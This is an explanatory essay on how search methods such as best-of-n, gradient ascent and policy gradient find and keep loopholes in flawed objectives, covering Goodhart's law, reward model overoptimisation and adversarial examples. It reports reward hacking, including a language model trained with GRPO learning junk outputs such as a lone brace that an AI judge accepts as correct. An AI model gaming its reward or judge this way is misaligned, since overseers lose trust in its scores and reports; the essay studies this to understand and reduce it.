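# How the search method shapes which exploits an optimiser finds and keeps

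## What is a loophole in an objective, and what are the parts of a search method?

Optimisation is the search for a candidate that scores highly on a numerical measure. A candidate can be a bridge design, a computer program, the answer to a question or the full set of weights in a neural network. The measure usually stands in for something harder to write down, and optimisers have often raised the score in ways their designers did not want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected around 60 such cases. One response is to repair the score, but the search method also matters, because two methods working on the same faulty score can find different faults and differ in which ones they keep.

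An example from Krakovna and colleagues illustrates the terms. A teacher marks homework by the number of correct answers, and a pupil copies a classmate's sheet. The mark is the *objective*, the score that the search actually raises; other writers call it the proxy, the reward or the fitness function. The *intended goal* is what the teacher wanted the mark to measure, which is whether the pupil has learned the material. A *loophole* is a region where the objective is high but the candidate misses the intended goal. Here it covers every way of handing in correct answers without learning the material, including copying. An *exploit* is a particular candidate that uses the loophole, in this case this pupil copying this classmate's sheet.

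The same terms apply to a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its objective rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the red block to line up with the blue one.

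A loophole in an objective exists whether or not a search ever reaches it, and a search can reach it without any intent to cheat. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), in its summary of the research literature, treats the gap between proxy and true quality as a property of the proxy. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution to a slightly wrong specification, while a poorer one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call the belief that training yields a model that really does optimise its objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". They argue that this assumption fails in practice, partly because of *optimisation error*, in which an algorithm with limited computing power returns something short of the best candidate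 available to it. So even if we correctly identify an objective's highest-scoring point, we can't tell from the objective alone what a search will return.

### Proposal and retention

Every search method has a *proposal rule*, which determines the next candidate to score, and a *retention rule*, which determines what to do with the result. Evolutionary theory makes the same division. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Stadler writes one generation of evolution as the product of a transmission term, which gives the chance that mutation or recombination turns one type into another, and a selection term, which gives the growth of each type. He can separate the two terms because variation arises independently of the selection that then acts on it. Other searches are harder to divide, but six common ones can all be described this way.

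Exhaustive search proposes every candidate in turn, in a fixed order. It keeps the highest scorer so far.

Random sampling draws each candidate independently from a fixed distribution and keeps the highest scorer. When it stops after n draws, it is called *best-of-n*.

Gradient descent computes the slope of the objective at the current candidate and proposes a small step in the direction that improves the score (uphill here, though the method is called "descent" because low scores are conventionally good). The new candidate replaces the old one, so the search holds only one candidate at a time.

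Policy gradient is a form of reinforcement learning that samples behaviour from a *policy*, the rule a robot controller or language model uses to pick its actions. It then adjusts the policy to make better-scoring samples more likely, so it retains a behaviour as a probability rather than as a stored item.

An evolutionary search makes mutated or recombined copies of the members of a population. It keeps the high scorers as parents of the next generation and discards the rest.

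A person tuning by hand looks at the results so far, guesses what caused them, and makes a change based on that guess. They keep the change if it raises the score, unless it looks wrong for a reason the objective leaves out.

These families overlap. Evolution strategies keep one centre point and scatter random perturbations around it. In *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains*, Sigaud and Stulp (2018) describe them as close to gradient descent with a gradient estimated from samples. Pure random search differs from the other methods in their survey because one candidate's score has no influence on the choice of the next. It therefore needs no assumption about the objective, while the other methods rely on some smoothness, meaning that a good candidate must have fairly good ones near it.

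### Landscapes, basins and ramps

A *landscape* is the objective pictured as a height over the space of candidates. Stadler's formal version has three parts: a set of candidates, a notion of which candidates are neighbours, and a function that gives each candidate its score. People tend to forget the second part because a drawn map already shows which points are near each other. In a search, a candidate's neighbours are those the proposal rule can produce from it in one step. A peak is a candidate with no better neighbour. The *basin* of a peak is the set of starting points from which a local search ends there, and a *ramp* is a chain of small changes, each scoring better than the last, that leads to a loophole.

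Suppose that the four-bit string 1111 is a loophole, and that a search at 0011 flips one bit at a time and accepts only improvements. The shortest route to 1111 takes two flips and passes through either 1011 or 0111. If both score worse than 0011, the search can't get there in two flips. An evolutionary search whose population contains both 0011 and 1100 can reach 1111 in one step, because recombination can join the first half of 1100 to the second half of 0011 without scoring an intermediate string. The objective is the same in both cases, so how easily a search can reach the loophole depends on the moves it can make.

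Jones (1995) called this "one operator, one landscape". Each operator, or way of turning candidates into new ones, has its own landscape, so a method that uses several operators moves on several landscapes. In his dissertation, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search*, he ran hill-climbing backwards from a chosen point to map its basin, and could then accurately predict how long a particular climber would take to find that point. Calling a loophole hidden or obvious means little without naming the steps that a search can take. An exploit that lies thousands of mutations from any working design may be one edit away for someone who reads the scoring script's source code.

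### A toy landscape

In a small example, the candidates are the numbers from 0 to 1, and neighbours are numbers a short distance apart. The intended solution is the top of a broad hill and scores 0.9. The loophole is a plateau elsewhere on the line, 0.001 wide, where every point scores 1.0.

| | Isolated version | Ramped version |
|---|---|---|
| Intended solution | top of a broad hill, score 0.9 | top of a broad hill, score 0.9 |
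| Loophole | plateau 0.001 wide, score 1.0 | plateau 0.001 wide, score 1.0 |
| Ground around the loophole | score 0 | a slope covering 0.3 of the line rises to the plateau |

The two versions differ only around the plateau. In both, the loophole is the same size and scores 0.1 higher than the intended solution, so any method that scores both the loophole and the intended solution and keeps the higher-scoring one will keep the loophole. If a method ends up in different places on the two versions, the difference must come from the route it took.

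The isolated version is deliberately unusual. The best score on the line sits in a basin no wider than the plateau itself, whereas Stadler reports that better optima generally have larger basins, even on landscapes with random scores. Whether real loopholes look more like this or the ramped version depends on the objective and the steps available.

A line is also a poor guide to spaces with many dimensions. If scores are random, a point on a line beats both its neighbours one time in three. A string of 20 bits has 20 neighbours under single flips and beats them all only one time in 21. Stadler's count for such a random landscape is consistent with this, at 49,935 local optima among about 1.05 million strings. A more orderly landscape with the same number of strings, taken from a physics model of interacting magnetic spins, had just 70. A climber in many dimensions may thus meet far fewer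 dead ends than a drawing on paper suggests. Blind sampling does worse in many dimensions, because a small region fills a smaller share of the space. A region that spans a tenth of the range on each of 20 axes fills one part in 10^20, and a neural network can have billions of axes.

### How hard did the search push?

*Optimisation pressure* is how far a search moves the result away from what an unguided draw would give. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures it in bits, as the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. An outcome in the top half counts for one bit, and an outcome in the top 1/1024 counts for ten. Choosing the best of 2^k random draws is, in the usual shorthand, k bits of optimisation. A point on the toy plateau is in the top thousandth, so it is worth about 10 bits.

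It is worth 10 bits in both the isolated and the ramped versions, because the measure depends only on how rare the result is, not on how a method reached it. Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure left out the number of trials and the structure of the surrounding space. He replied that he had left out the structure deliberately because it depends on who is searching. For example, the neighbourhood of a problem for a human mind differs from the one that natural selection works through in DNA.

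The second measure is *KL divergence*, which compares two probability distributions. If p is the distribution of candidates before the search and q is the distribution after it, the KL divergence is the average of log(q/p) over candidates drawn from q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The two measures agree in a simple case from OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. If a search draws samples until one lands in a chosen subset, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the subset's probability. For the toy plateau, that is −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats, which is again 10 bits.

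For best-of-n, researchers commonly use the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 1000 it gives about 5.9 nats. This is less than 6.9 because the best of a thousand draws does not always fall in the top thousandth. The growth is slow, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gained only about 4 nats by going from 1,000 draws to 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. It is nearly exact when no two candidates tie and the same candidate is unlikely to come up twice. With only two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, however many draws the search makes. Ties on a plateau also limit the divergence. On the toy landscape, with ties broken at random, best-of-n can at most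 land on the plateau every time, so the divergence stops at 6.9 nats, while the formula gives 10 at n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. A policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without raising the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding almost no divergence. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across algorithms. It remains useful within a single method.

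The effect of stronger selection on the intended goal depends on how the objective differs from that goal. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four variants. In the regressional variant, the objective is the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise. In the extremal variant, selection pushes candidates into a region where the old relation between objective and goal no longer holds; the toy plateau is an example. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link that made the objective informative, as when a teacher changes the recorded grades. The adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own goals, such as the people in colonial India who, in a possibly legendary story, bred cobras to collect the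 bounty on dead ones.

Regressional error alone is fairly mild. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of every gain in the objective is a gain in the goal, so the goal keeps rising. Gao and colleagues saw the true score rise and then fall, so either the noise had a different distribution or another variant was at work. Maier and colleagues think that the damaging regime, where more optimisation makes the true outcome worse, is plausibly the default, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The second claim looks easier to defend, because the first rests on the absence of any proof that a given gap between objective and goal is harmless.

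These measures and categories don't identify which loophole a given search will use. That also depends on the proposal and retention rules, and one recent experiment measured something close to each. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common version of policy gradient, and used a second language model to judge the answers. Some of these judges accept junk, such as a lone opening brace, as a correct solution. Before training, the experimenters estimated how often the model produced each of 14 junk patterns and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They called the product of these two rates *exposure*. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in 6 runs,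 and the model's production rate alone in 2. The setting was artificial, because the original model produced the patterns too rarely and the experimenters had to plant them by fine-tuning. Still, a junk pattern took hold only if the model produced it often enough and the judge accepted it.

For any search against a flawed objective, we therefore need to find out which loopholes its proposals reach and which of those its retention rule keeps.

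## What do random sampling and exhaustive search find?

Exhaustive search evaluates every point, so the scores around a loophole don't affect whether it finds the loophole. If a loophole outscores every candidate that meets the intended goal, the search is certain to return an exploit. On the toy landscape, a grid of 2,000 evenly spaced points always includes at least one on the plateau, so searching the whole grid returns a plateau point with or without a ramp.

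The size of the search space usually prevents exhaustive search. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) estimate that they would have had to search more than 10^2000 sequences of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A computer scoring a billion sequences a second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10^27. Exhaustive search is therefore mostly useful in small spaces, such as the space of very short programs.

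### Programs that pass the tests

Some program synthesisers work by enumeration. They try short programs first and return the first one that passes a set of tests.

Suppose someone wants a program to recognise leap years and supplies four tests: 2000 and 2024 are leap years, and 2019 and 2022 are not. A program synthesiser first tries rules of the form "the year leaves remainder b when divided by a", starting from the smallest a. No rule with a divisor of 1 or 2 passes. With a divisor of 3, both leap years leave remainder 2 and both ordinary years leave remainder 0, so the search stops and returns "a leap year leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3". This rule passes every test but wrongly classifies 2003 as a leap year.

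A fifth test, that 2020 is a leap year, eliminates this rule, and the search goes on to "divisible by 4". That rule is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. If the user adds 1900 as a sixth test, no rule that uses a single remainder passes, and the synthesiser has to try longer programs.

The correct program passes all of these test sets, but so do many others, and the search returns whichever it tries first. Trying short programs first tends to exclude programs that just list the answers to the tests, because the list grows with each test. However, it also favours any passing rule that is simpler than the true one, and a faster computer wouldn't change which program the search returns.

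### How many draws does it take to hit a loophole?

Random sampling doesn't need a ramp either, but it finds a loophole only in proportion to the loophole's share of the sampling distribution. If that share is p, the chance that n independent draws hit it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the toy plateau, p is 0.001 if the draws are uniform. A hundred draws have about a 10% chance of hitting it, 693 have an even chance, and 2,995 have a 95% chance. These numbers are the same for the isolated and ramped versions, since a draw that lands on the slope doesn't affect the next one. However, if the ramp rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, its top tenth also scores above 0.9, so the search has an even chance of beating the intended solution after 23 draws.

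If each draw has a small probability p of landing in a region, uniform sampling needs about 0.69/p draws for an even chance of hitting it. The region in the earlier example with 20 axes fills one part in 10^20 of the space, so it would take about 7 × 10^19 draws. Uniform sampling therefore rarely finds any specific loophole or intended solution in a large space.

When best-of-n draws its candidates from a trained language model, almost all of them are fluent answers to the question, and strings of random tokens almost never appear. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can return only what the original model could already produce, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how likely the model was to produce that exploit and on the number of draws.

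Best-of-n on a trained model is a random search over plausible candidates, so the exploits it finds tend to look plausible too. Kwa and colleagues studied *reward models*, which score answers by how much people would like them. A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Kwa and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to find strings that one such model scored highly. The language model Llama 2-chat gave the best of these strings a log-probability of about −1,340, or roughly one chance in 10^582, so best-of-n on Llama 2-chat will never draw it. It will often draw a long, confident and wrong answer, and if the reward model scores such answers highly, a few dozen draws may be enough to find this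 exploit.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Besides having loopholes, most scores are a little wrong everywhere, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law:

score = true value + error

with the error independent of the true value. What hard selection does then depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of a large error falls at least exponentially fast. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential.

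The table below shows the average true value of the candidates that selection keeps in the two cases. True value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has the same distribution in one column, and in the other it follows a power law, in which the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for every x above 1.

| Candidates kept | Normal error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
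| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 1 in 100 by score | 1.9 | 0.74 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.31 |
| Top 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

With normal error, harder selection keeps paying off. With power-law error, mild selection helps, but the gain is almost gone by the top millionth.

When value and error are both normally distributed, the most likely way to reach a very high score, say 10, is to get 5 from each, because getting 10 from either alone is vastly less probable. When error follows the power law instead, an error of 10 or more comes up once in 1,000 draws, while a value above 3 together with an error above 7 comes up about once in 254,000. Almost every candidate with a score above 10 therefore has a huge error and an ordinary value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes how light tails produce compromises between value and error, while heavy tails produce outcomes that are nearly all one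 or the other.

Kwa and colleagues prove that both patterns occur in a search that keeps only candidates above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to that of an unselected draw. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

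In the table, the power-law error has the smaller variance (0.75 against 1), so its score correlates more strongly with true value over all candidates (0.76 against 0.71). Someone who used correlation to choose a score for hard selection would therefore choose the wrong one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, show how misleading a high correlation can be. They ask how tightly one can select before score and goal stop being positively correlated among the remaining candidates. For an overall correlation of 0.99 and normal error, they estimate that one can select down to about one candidate in 50 billion. With power-law error and a bounded goal, they advise against keeping less than the top 14%. At a correlation of 0.9, that limit is the top 49%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

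Best-of-n has some protection that other methods lack. Kwa and colleagues also show that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at almost no KL divergence by producing extreme outputs very rarely. Best-of-n cannot concentrate on extremes in this way because it selects from only n draws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the expected reward of best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n for a class of rewards that includes some heavy tails, and concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for that class. However, the class excludes power laws like the one in the table, and a bound on expected reward gives little information about the true value of the selected outputs.

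### Errors that depend on the candidate

The obvious objection is that real errors depend on the candidate. A judge of essays makes larger mistakes about some essays than others, and a search can select for the kind that the judge gets wrong.

Kwa and colleagues accept this objection and give an example in which light tails don't help. True value is again normal with standard deviation 1. Candidates with a value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all other candidates have no error. The score is unbiased at every level of value, but a score of 6 is almost always a mediocre candidate with a lucky error, because an honest 6 is so much rarer. However hard the selection, the expected value of what it keeps stays below 1, whereas with independent normal error it would keep growing. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but on these numbers it is 1, because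 the very highest scores go mostly to candidates near the top of the mediocre range.)

Kwa and colleagues think something similar happens in real reward models. When they sampled scores from two of them, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which should have made hard selection safe under independence. But Gao and colleagues had seen the true score fall under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that the errors depend on the answers, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

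When the error depends on the goal, selecting on the score can also do worse on average than a random draw, which cannot happen when the error is independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. It is enough for the error's tail to be thickest among the worst candidates.

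Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out a more ordinary case. Each answer to a problem is either correct or incorrect, and the two groups have different normal distributions of reward-model scores. Best-of-n succeeds when the best-scoring correct answer beats the best-scoring incorrect one. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers are more spread out, a few draws help and many draws hurt, with accuracy eventually going to zero. The crossover comes at roughly

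n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. So a modest change in how much a reward model's scores for wrong answers vary can determine whether anyone notices the problem.

The condition seems to be common. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Across the settings they summarised, correct answers had a higher mean score, but incorrect answers often had a larger variance. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), standard evaluations would miss this because they grade reward models on averages over typical answers, while best-of-n picks from the extreme tail.

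### Selecting less greedily

One remedy is to stop drawing earlier. Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the scores as they come in, treat the group with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stop drawing once they pass the estimated n*. This method needs no answer key and saves computation, but it improved accuracy only on problems where extra draws were doing harm.

Another option is to draw the winner at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a greater chance, instead of always taking the top scorer. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this softer selection on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. As the number of candidates grew, winners more often had overoptimistic scores. Softer selection reduced the problem only modestly, and no single degree of softness was best for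 both task performance and safety under every type of scoring error.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers. It trains a small *predictor* network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The predictor does poorly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is to the reward model. The selection rule subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward and picks the answer with the highest result. The paper calls this *pessimism* because it assumes the worst where the score is uncertain.

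In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first.

The next table shows the percentage accuracy of a small Llama model at the best number of draws and then at 512 draws. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, MATH-500 has harder ones, and BigBench-Hard has reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K answers.

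| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removes most but not quite all of the decline on GSM8K, although Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as rising steadily with more draws. On the two harder benchmarks, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer. This supports using the penalty, but it also suggests that the reward model added nothing useful on those benchmarks.

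The rule has several drawbacks. Someone has to train the predictor, although this takes only prompts and the model's own answers, not human labels. Each candidate needs two extra passes through a network, so the penalty takes about as much compute as the reward. The weight on the penalty also needs tuning. On GSM8K, a weight of 0.8 gave 81.0% at 512 draws, while 0.2 gave 72.5%, hardly better than no penalty. A more accurate predictor can also make selection worse. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but led to worse answers being selected, because they predicted unfamiliar answers well too.

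The most serious drawback of pessimism is that it favours typical answers. Much of the gain on GSM8K seems to come from rejecting answers in the wrong format, which are easy to recognise as unusual. But the penalty can also mark down a correct answer reached by an unusual method. When a search draws hundreds of candidates to find a rare good answer, pessimism can therefore suppress that answer as well as exploits.

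## When does following a gradient lead to a loophole?

If the objective can be differentiated, a search can follow its slope instead of drawing candidates at random. The update rule is

new x = x + η × ∇f(x)

Here x is the current candidate, f is the objective, and ∇f(x) is the gradient, the list of slopes of f along each coordinate of x. The learning rate η sets the step size. Each coordinate moves in proportion to its own slope, so a small enough step raises the score unless every slope is zero. The rule works only if f has slopes, so it can't be used on scores such as the number of tests a program passes.

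The gradient depends only on the landscape immediately around x. On the isolated version of the toy landscape, the ground around the plateau is flat, so a search that starts there doesn't move. A search reaches the loophole only if it starts on the plateau, which happens for 0.1% of random starts. On the ramped version, every start on the slope leads up to the plateau, so about 30% of random starts reach the loophole.

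How much it helps to restart the search from new random points depends on the width of the loophole's basin. Two starts give a 51% chance of reaching the ramped loophole, but the isolated one takes 693 starts for a 50% chance, the same number as with random sampling.

The 30% figure also depends on the steps being small. If the ramp rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line over 0.3 of the landscape, its slope is about 3.3. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step covers 0.033, which is 33 times the width of the plateau, so the search will usually jump over it. With a learning rate of 0.0001, each step covers 0.00033, which is short enough to land on the plateau, but the climb can take 900 steps.

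### Many small changes at once

The gradient gives a slope for every coordinate, however many there are, so a search can use it to find exploits that random sampling would practically never reach. For example, the input might be a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total. The objective is a weighted sum of these values, with positive and negative weights whose average size is 0.01. The search may change each value by at most 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image file and too small a change to see.

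If the search raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, all the changes push the score the same way:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If it picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

which is 388 times smaller. Taking the best of a billion random patterns would improve this only to about 0.09. Exactly one of the 2^150,528 possible patterns has every sign right, so on Yudkowsky's measure finding it counts for 150,528 bits of optimisation. The gradient supplies it in one calculation. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for calculating gradients in neural networks, typically costs only a few times as much as scoring the image once, whereas testing the inputs one at a time would take 150,528 extra evaluations.

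Each change in this exploit adds at most a trace to the score, so inspecting the inputs one by one would reveal nothing odd. In 2013, researchers showed that image classifiers have this weakness. They switched a classifier's label by making changes too small to see, and called the altered images *adversarial examples*. The sum above was an early explanation. Real networks aren't linear, so stronger attacks recalculate the gradient after each small step. Training a classifier on adversarial examples makes it harder to fool, but the underlying problem remains wherever a search tries to raise a learned score. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* is part of a literature on this problem in engineering and biology. Kwa and colleagues also used a gradient-guided search to find their improbable high-scoring string.

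### Garrabrant's question

All this shows that a gradient search can be far stronger than random sampling, but it doesn't settle whether the gradient search does more damage when both reach the same score. Scott Garrabrant asked this in 2019. He often pictured optimisation as drawing samples until one scored highly, but he doubted that this described local search well.

Garrabrant's example was a system that designs rockets. In one procedure, the system optimises a design against a written specification, and people sample its designs until they find one they approve of. In the other, it also optimises for the approval that an accurate model of a person predicts. Garrabrant worried more about the second. He wanted to keep human approval as an independent test, and he suspected that approval is a good guide to value among sampled plans but a poor one among plans that a local search has optimised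 for approval.

He proposed an experiment with two functions, a true function V and a proxy U. The experimenter draws one set of points from a fixed distribution and makes a second set by running a local search on U from points drawn the same way. The experimenter then keeps only the points whose proxy scores fall in the same narrow, high band and compares the average true values of the two sets. Without this filtering, the optimised points might look worse only because they had higher proxy scores.

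Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran a version of this and posted the results. Their true function was a neural network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, which they trained on 1,023 random data points because untrained networks were too smooth and too similar. The proxy was a network of the same shape, trained to match the true function's values at 50 points. They drew a million points uniformly, moved each one 50 gradient steps on the proxy, and compared the points before and after within narrow bands of proxy score. They averaged the results over ten runs of the whole process.

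The gradient-optimised points fairly consistently scored worse on the true function than sampled points with the same proxy score. After the experimenters trained the proxy to match the true function's gradients at the sampled points, the optimised points did significantly better than the sampled ones. As a check, they replaced the gradient search with picking the best of 100 random points. This gave the same true values as plain sampling, as expected, because the number of points rejected doesn't affect the true values of points with a given proxy score.

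A proxy can be good for sampling and bad for gradients. Suppose the candidates lie on a line, and the true value is a wave of height 1 that completes one cycle along it. The proxy adds an error, a wave of height 0.1 that completes 100 cycles. The error has a hundredth of the true value's variance, so a random draw with a high score nearly always has a high true value. But the error's slopes are ten times as steep, which puts a small peak in every hundredth of the line. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops, and nearly all of the score it gains is error. Similarly, a network fitted to 50 values can get the heights about right and the slopes wrong. That would explain the first result, and fitting the slopes directly would explain the reversal.

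A theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supports part of this account. It compares two ways of valuing the policies of a reinforcement learning system. If changing some policy in a particular direction raises one value and lowers the other, the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If their gradients point the same way wherever neither is zero, they rank all policies identically, and the search has nothing to exploit. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's second proxy matched the true gradients only approximately and at a limited number of points, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their result.

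The experiment is small, with ten pairs of tiny random functions and one search length. One reply to Garrabrant's question also objected that random functions don't reflect how proxies usually fail. In the story of the Soviet nail factory judged on the number of nails it made, the factory produced huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because it could trade size for quantity. The proxy left out size, which competed with the number of nails, and a random error has no such structure.

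### Narrow peaks or broad basins?

Other replies disagreed about which method is more dangerous. One pointed out that if the error has narrow peaks with wide bases, as in the ramped version of the toy landscape, a gradient search will climb them while random sampling rarely hits the tops. The same reply also argued that following the proxy still tends to raise the true value if the true function's slope and the error's slope are unrelated, because the proxy's slope is the sum of the two. When they are equally steep, about half of the proxy's gain from a small step is a gain in true value. When the error is three times as steep, the share is about a tenth. Even at that low rate, a search that takes many steps may end up with better candidates than random sampling would have found. The reply therefore suggested comparing the best candidates from each method, whereas Garrabrant's experiment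 compares candidates with equal scores.

Comparing methods at equal effort helps someone choose a design, because it shows the best one each method can deliver. Someone deciding how far to trust a score of 0.95 also needs to know whether its meaning depends on the search that produced it, and only a comparison at equal scores shows that.

Another reply was that local search should be safer for designing the rocket. Water flowing downhill in the United States is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, even though Death Valley is lower, because a far larger area drains into the Mississippi. A working rocket probably has many almost-working rockets around it, while a design that spells out a persuasive message to the experimenter stops working after a few small changes, so a local search would usually end at a working rocket.

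The argument is plausible for exploits that need many parts to be exactly right, but it doesn't cover the linear example, where every small step towards the exploit raises the score. It also assumes that good designs have wider basins than exploits do. Stadler's finding that better optima generally have larger basins doesn't support this assumption, because "better" means higher on the objective, and a loophole can be the highest point.

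A third reply attributed most of the difference to optimisation strength. Random sampling usually stops at a plan that people barely approve of, while local search continues to one with very high approval. The respondent would be about equally worried by both methods if sampling somehow reached an equally high score. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's results are evidence against this as a general rule, because the two methods' true values differed at equal scores, and which method had the higher true value depended on how the proxy had been fitted.

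### Gradient ascent on learned models of designs

Offline design optimisation is a practical case close to Garrabrant's set-up. A laboratory has a fixed set of past designs, such as DNA sequences or materials, with a measurement for each, and it can't test many more. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) describes the usual two-stage procedure. The laboratory first fits a *surrogate*, a model that predicts the measurement from the design, and then searches for designs with high predicted values. The surrogate is the objective in this search, and gradient ascent is a common search method.

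The best designs are often unlike anything in the data, so the search has to leave the region where the surrogate has been checked. According to *ROOT* (2025), surrogates often predict erratically there. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) adds that success depends on whether the surrogate is reliable on the designs the search visits. Average accuracy on the existing data can't establish that reliability, just as a reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to best-of-n results.

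Several remedies limit where the gradient can lead. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) describes one method that produces adversarial designs with 50 gradient steps, then uses them to correct the surrogate. Another trains a classifier to tell the original designs from the optimised ones. How far the designs shift from the data depends on the number of steps, so the user can stop the search while the classifier still separates the two groups poorly. In *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, Dao and Nguyen (2025) penalise the surrogate's sharpness, a measure of how abruptly its output responds to small perturbations. They prove that reducing sharpness on the available data also limits it on unseen data, and they report improvements of up to 9.6% in the designs found.

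Gradient ascent doesn't always fail without such measures. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested it on short DNA sequences that control how active a gene is. Earlier work had led the experimenters to expect adversarial sequences that performed badly. The surrogate's predictions did keep rising without a matching rise in scores from the *oracle*, the scorer used for the final evaluation, but the sequences still performed well. The experimenters suggest that this may reflect the distribution of natural sequences or the way they split their data, but they leave the explanation open. If much of each step's gain is genuine, a search can produce good designs even when the surrogate's predictions are too high.

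### Tuning image generators through the reward model

Image generators allow a more direct test, because developers have tuned them both with and without the gradient of the reward. A diffusion model, the usual kind of generator, starts from random noise and removes it over a few dozen steps, and a reward model then scores the finished image. Because the reward model is a neural network, a developer can backpropagate from the score through the reward model and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) lists DRaFT as one such method and contrasts this approach with policy-gradient methods such as DDPO and Flow-GRPO, which use only the scores of sampled images.

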